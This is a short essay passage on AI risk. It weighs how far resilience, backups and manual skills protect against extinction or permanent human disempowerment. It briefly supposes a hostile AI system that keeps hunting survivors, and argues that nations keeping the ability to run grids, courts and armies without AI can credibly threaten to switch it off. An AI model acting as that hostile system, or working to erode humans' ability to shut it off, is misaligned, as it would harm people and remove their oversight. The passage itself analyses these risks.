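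Resilience protects less well against extinction. Dispersed stores of food and isolated communities could keep some people alive through a single disaster, such as an engineered pandemic that eventually died out, but they would do little against a hostile system that kept looking for survivors.

Backups are almost useless against permanent disempowerment, because hospitals and power stations might be working perfectly while people had no say in how they were run. Manual skills are more valuable, provided that people maintain them while they still have influence. A country that can run its power grid, courts and army without AI can credibly threaten to switch the AI off. But maintaining those skills costs money every year, so the competition that makes people dependent on AI also gives them a reason to abandon the skills they would need to stop depending on it.
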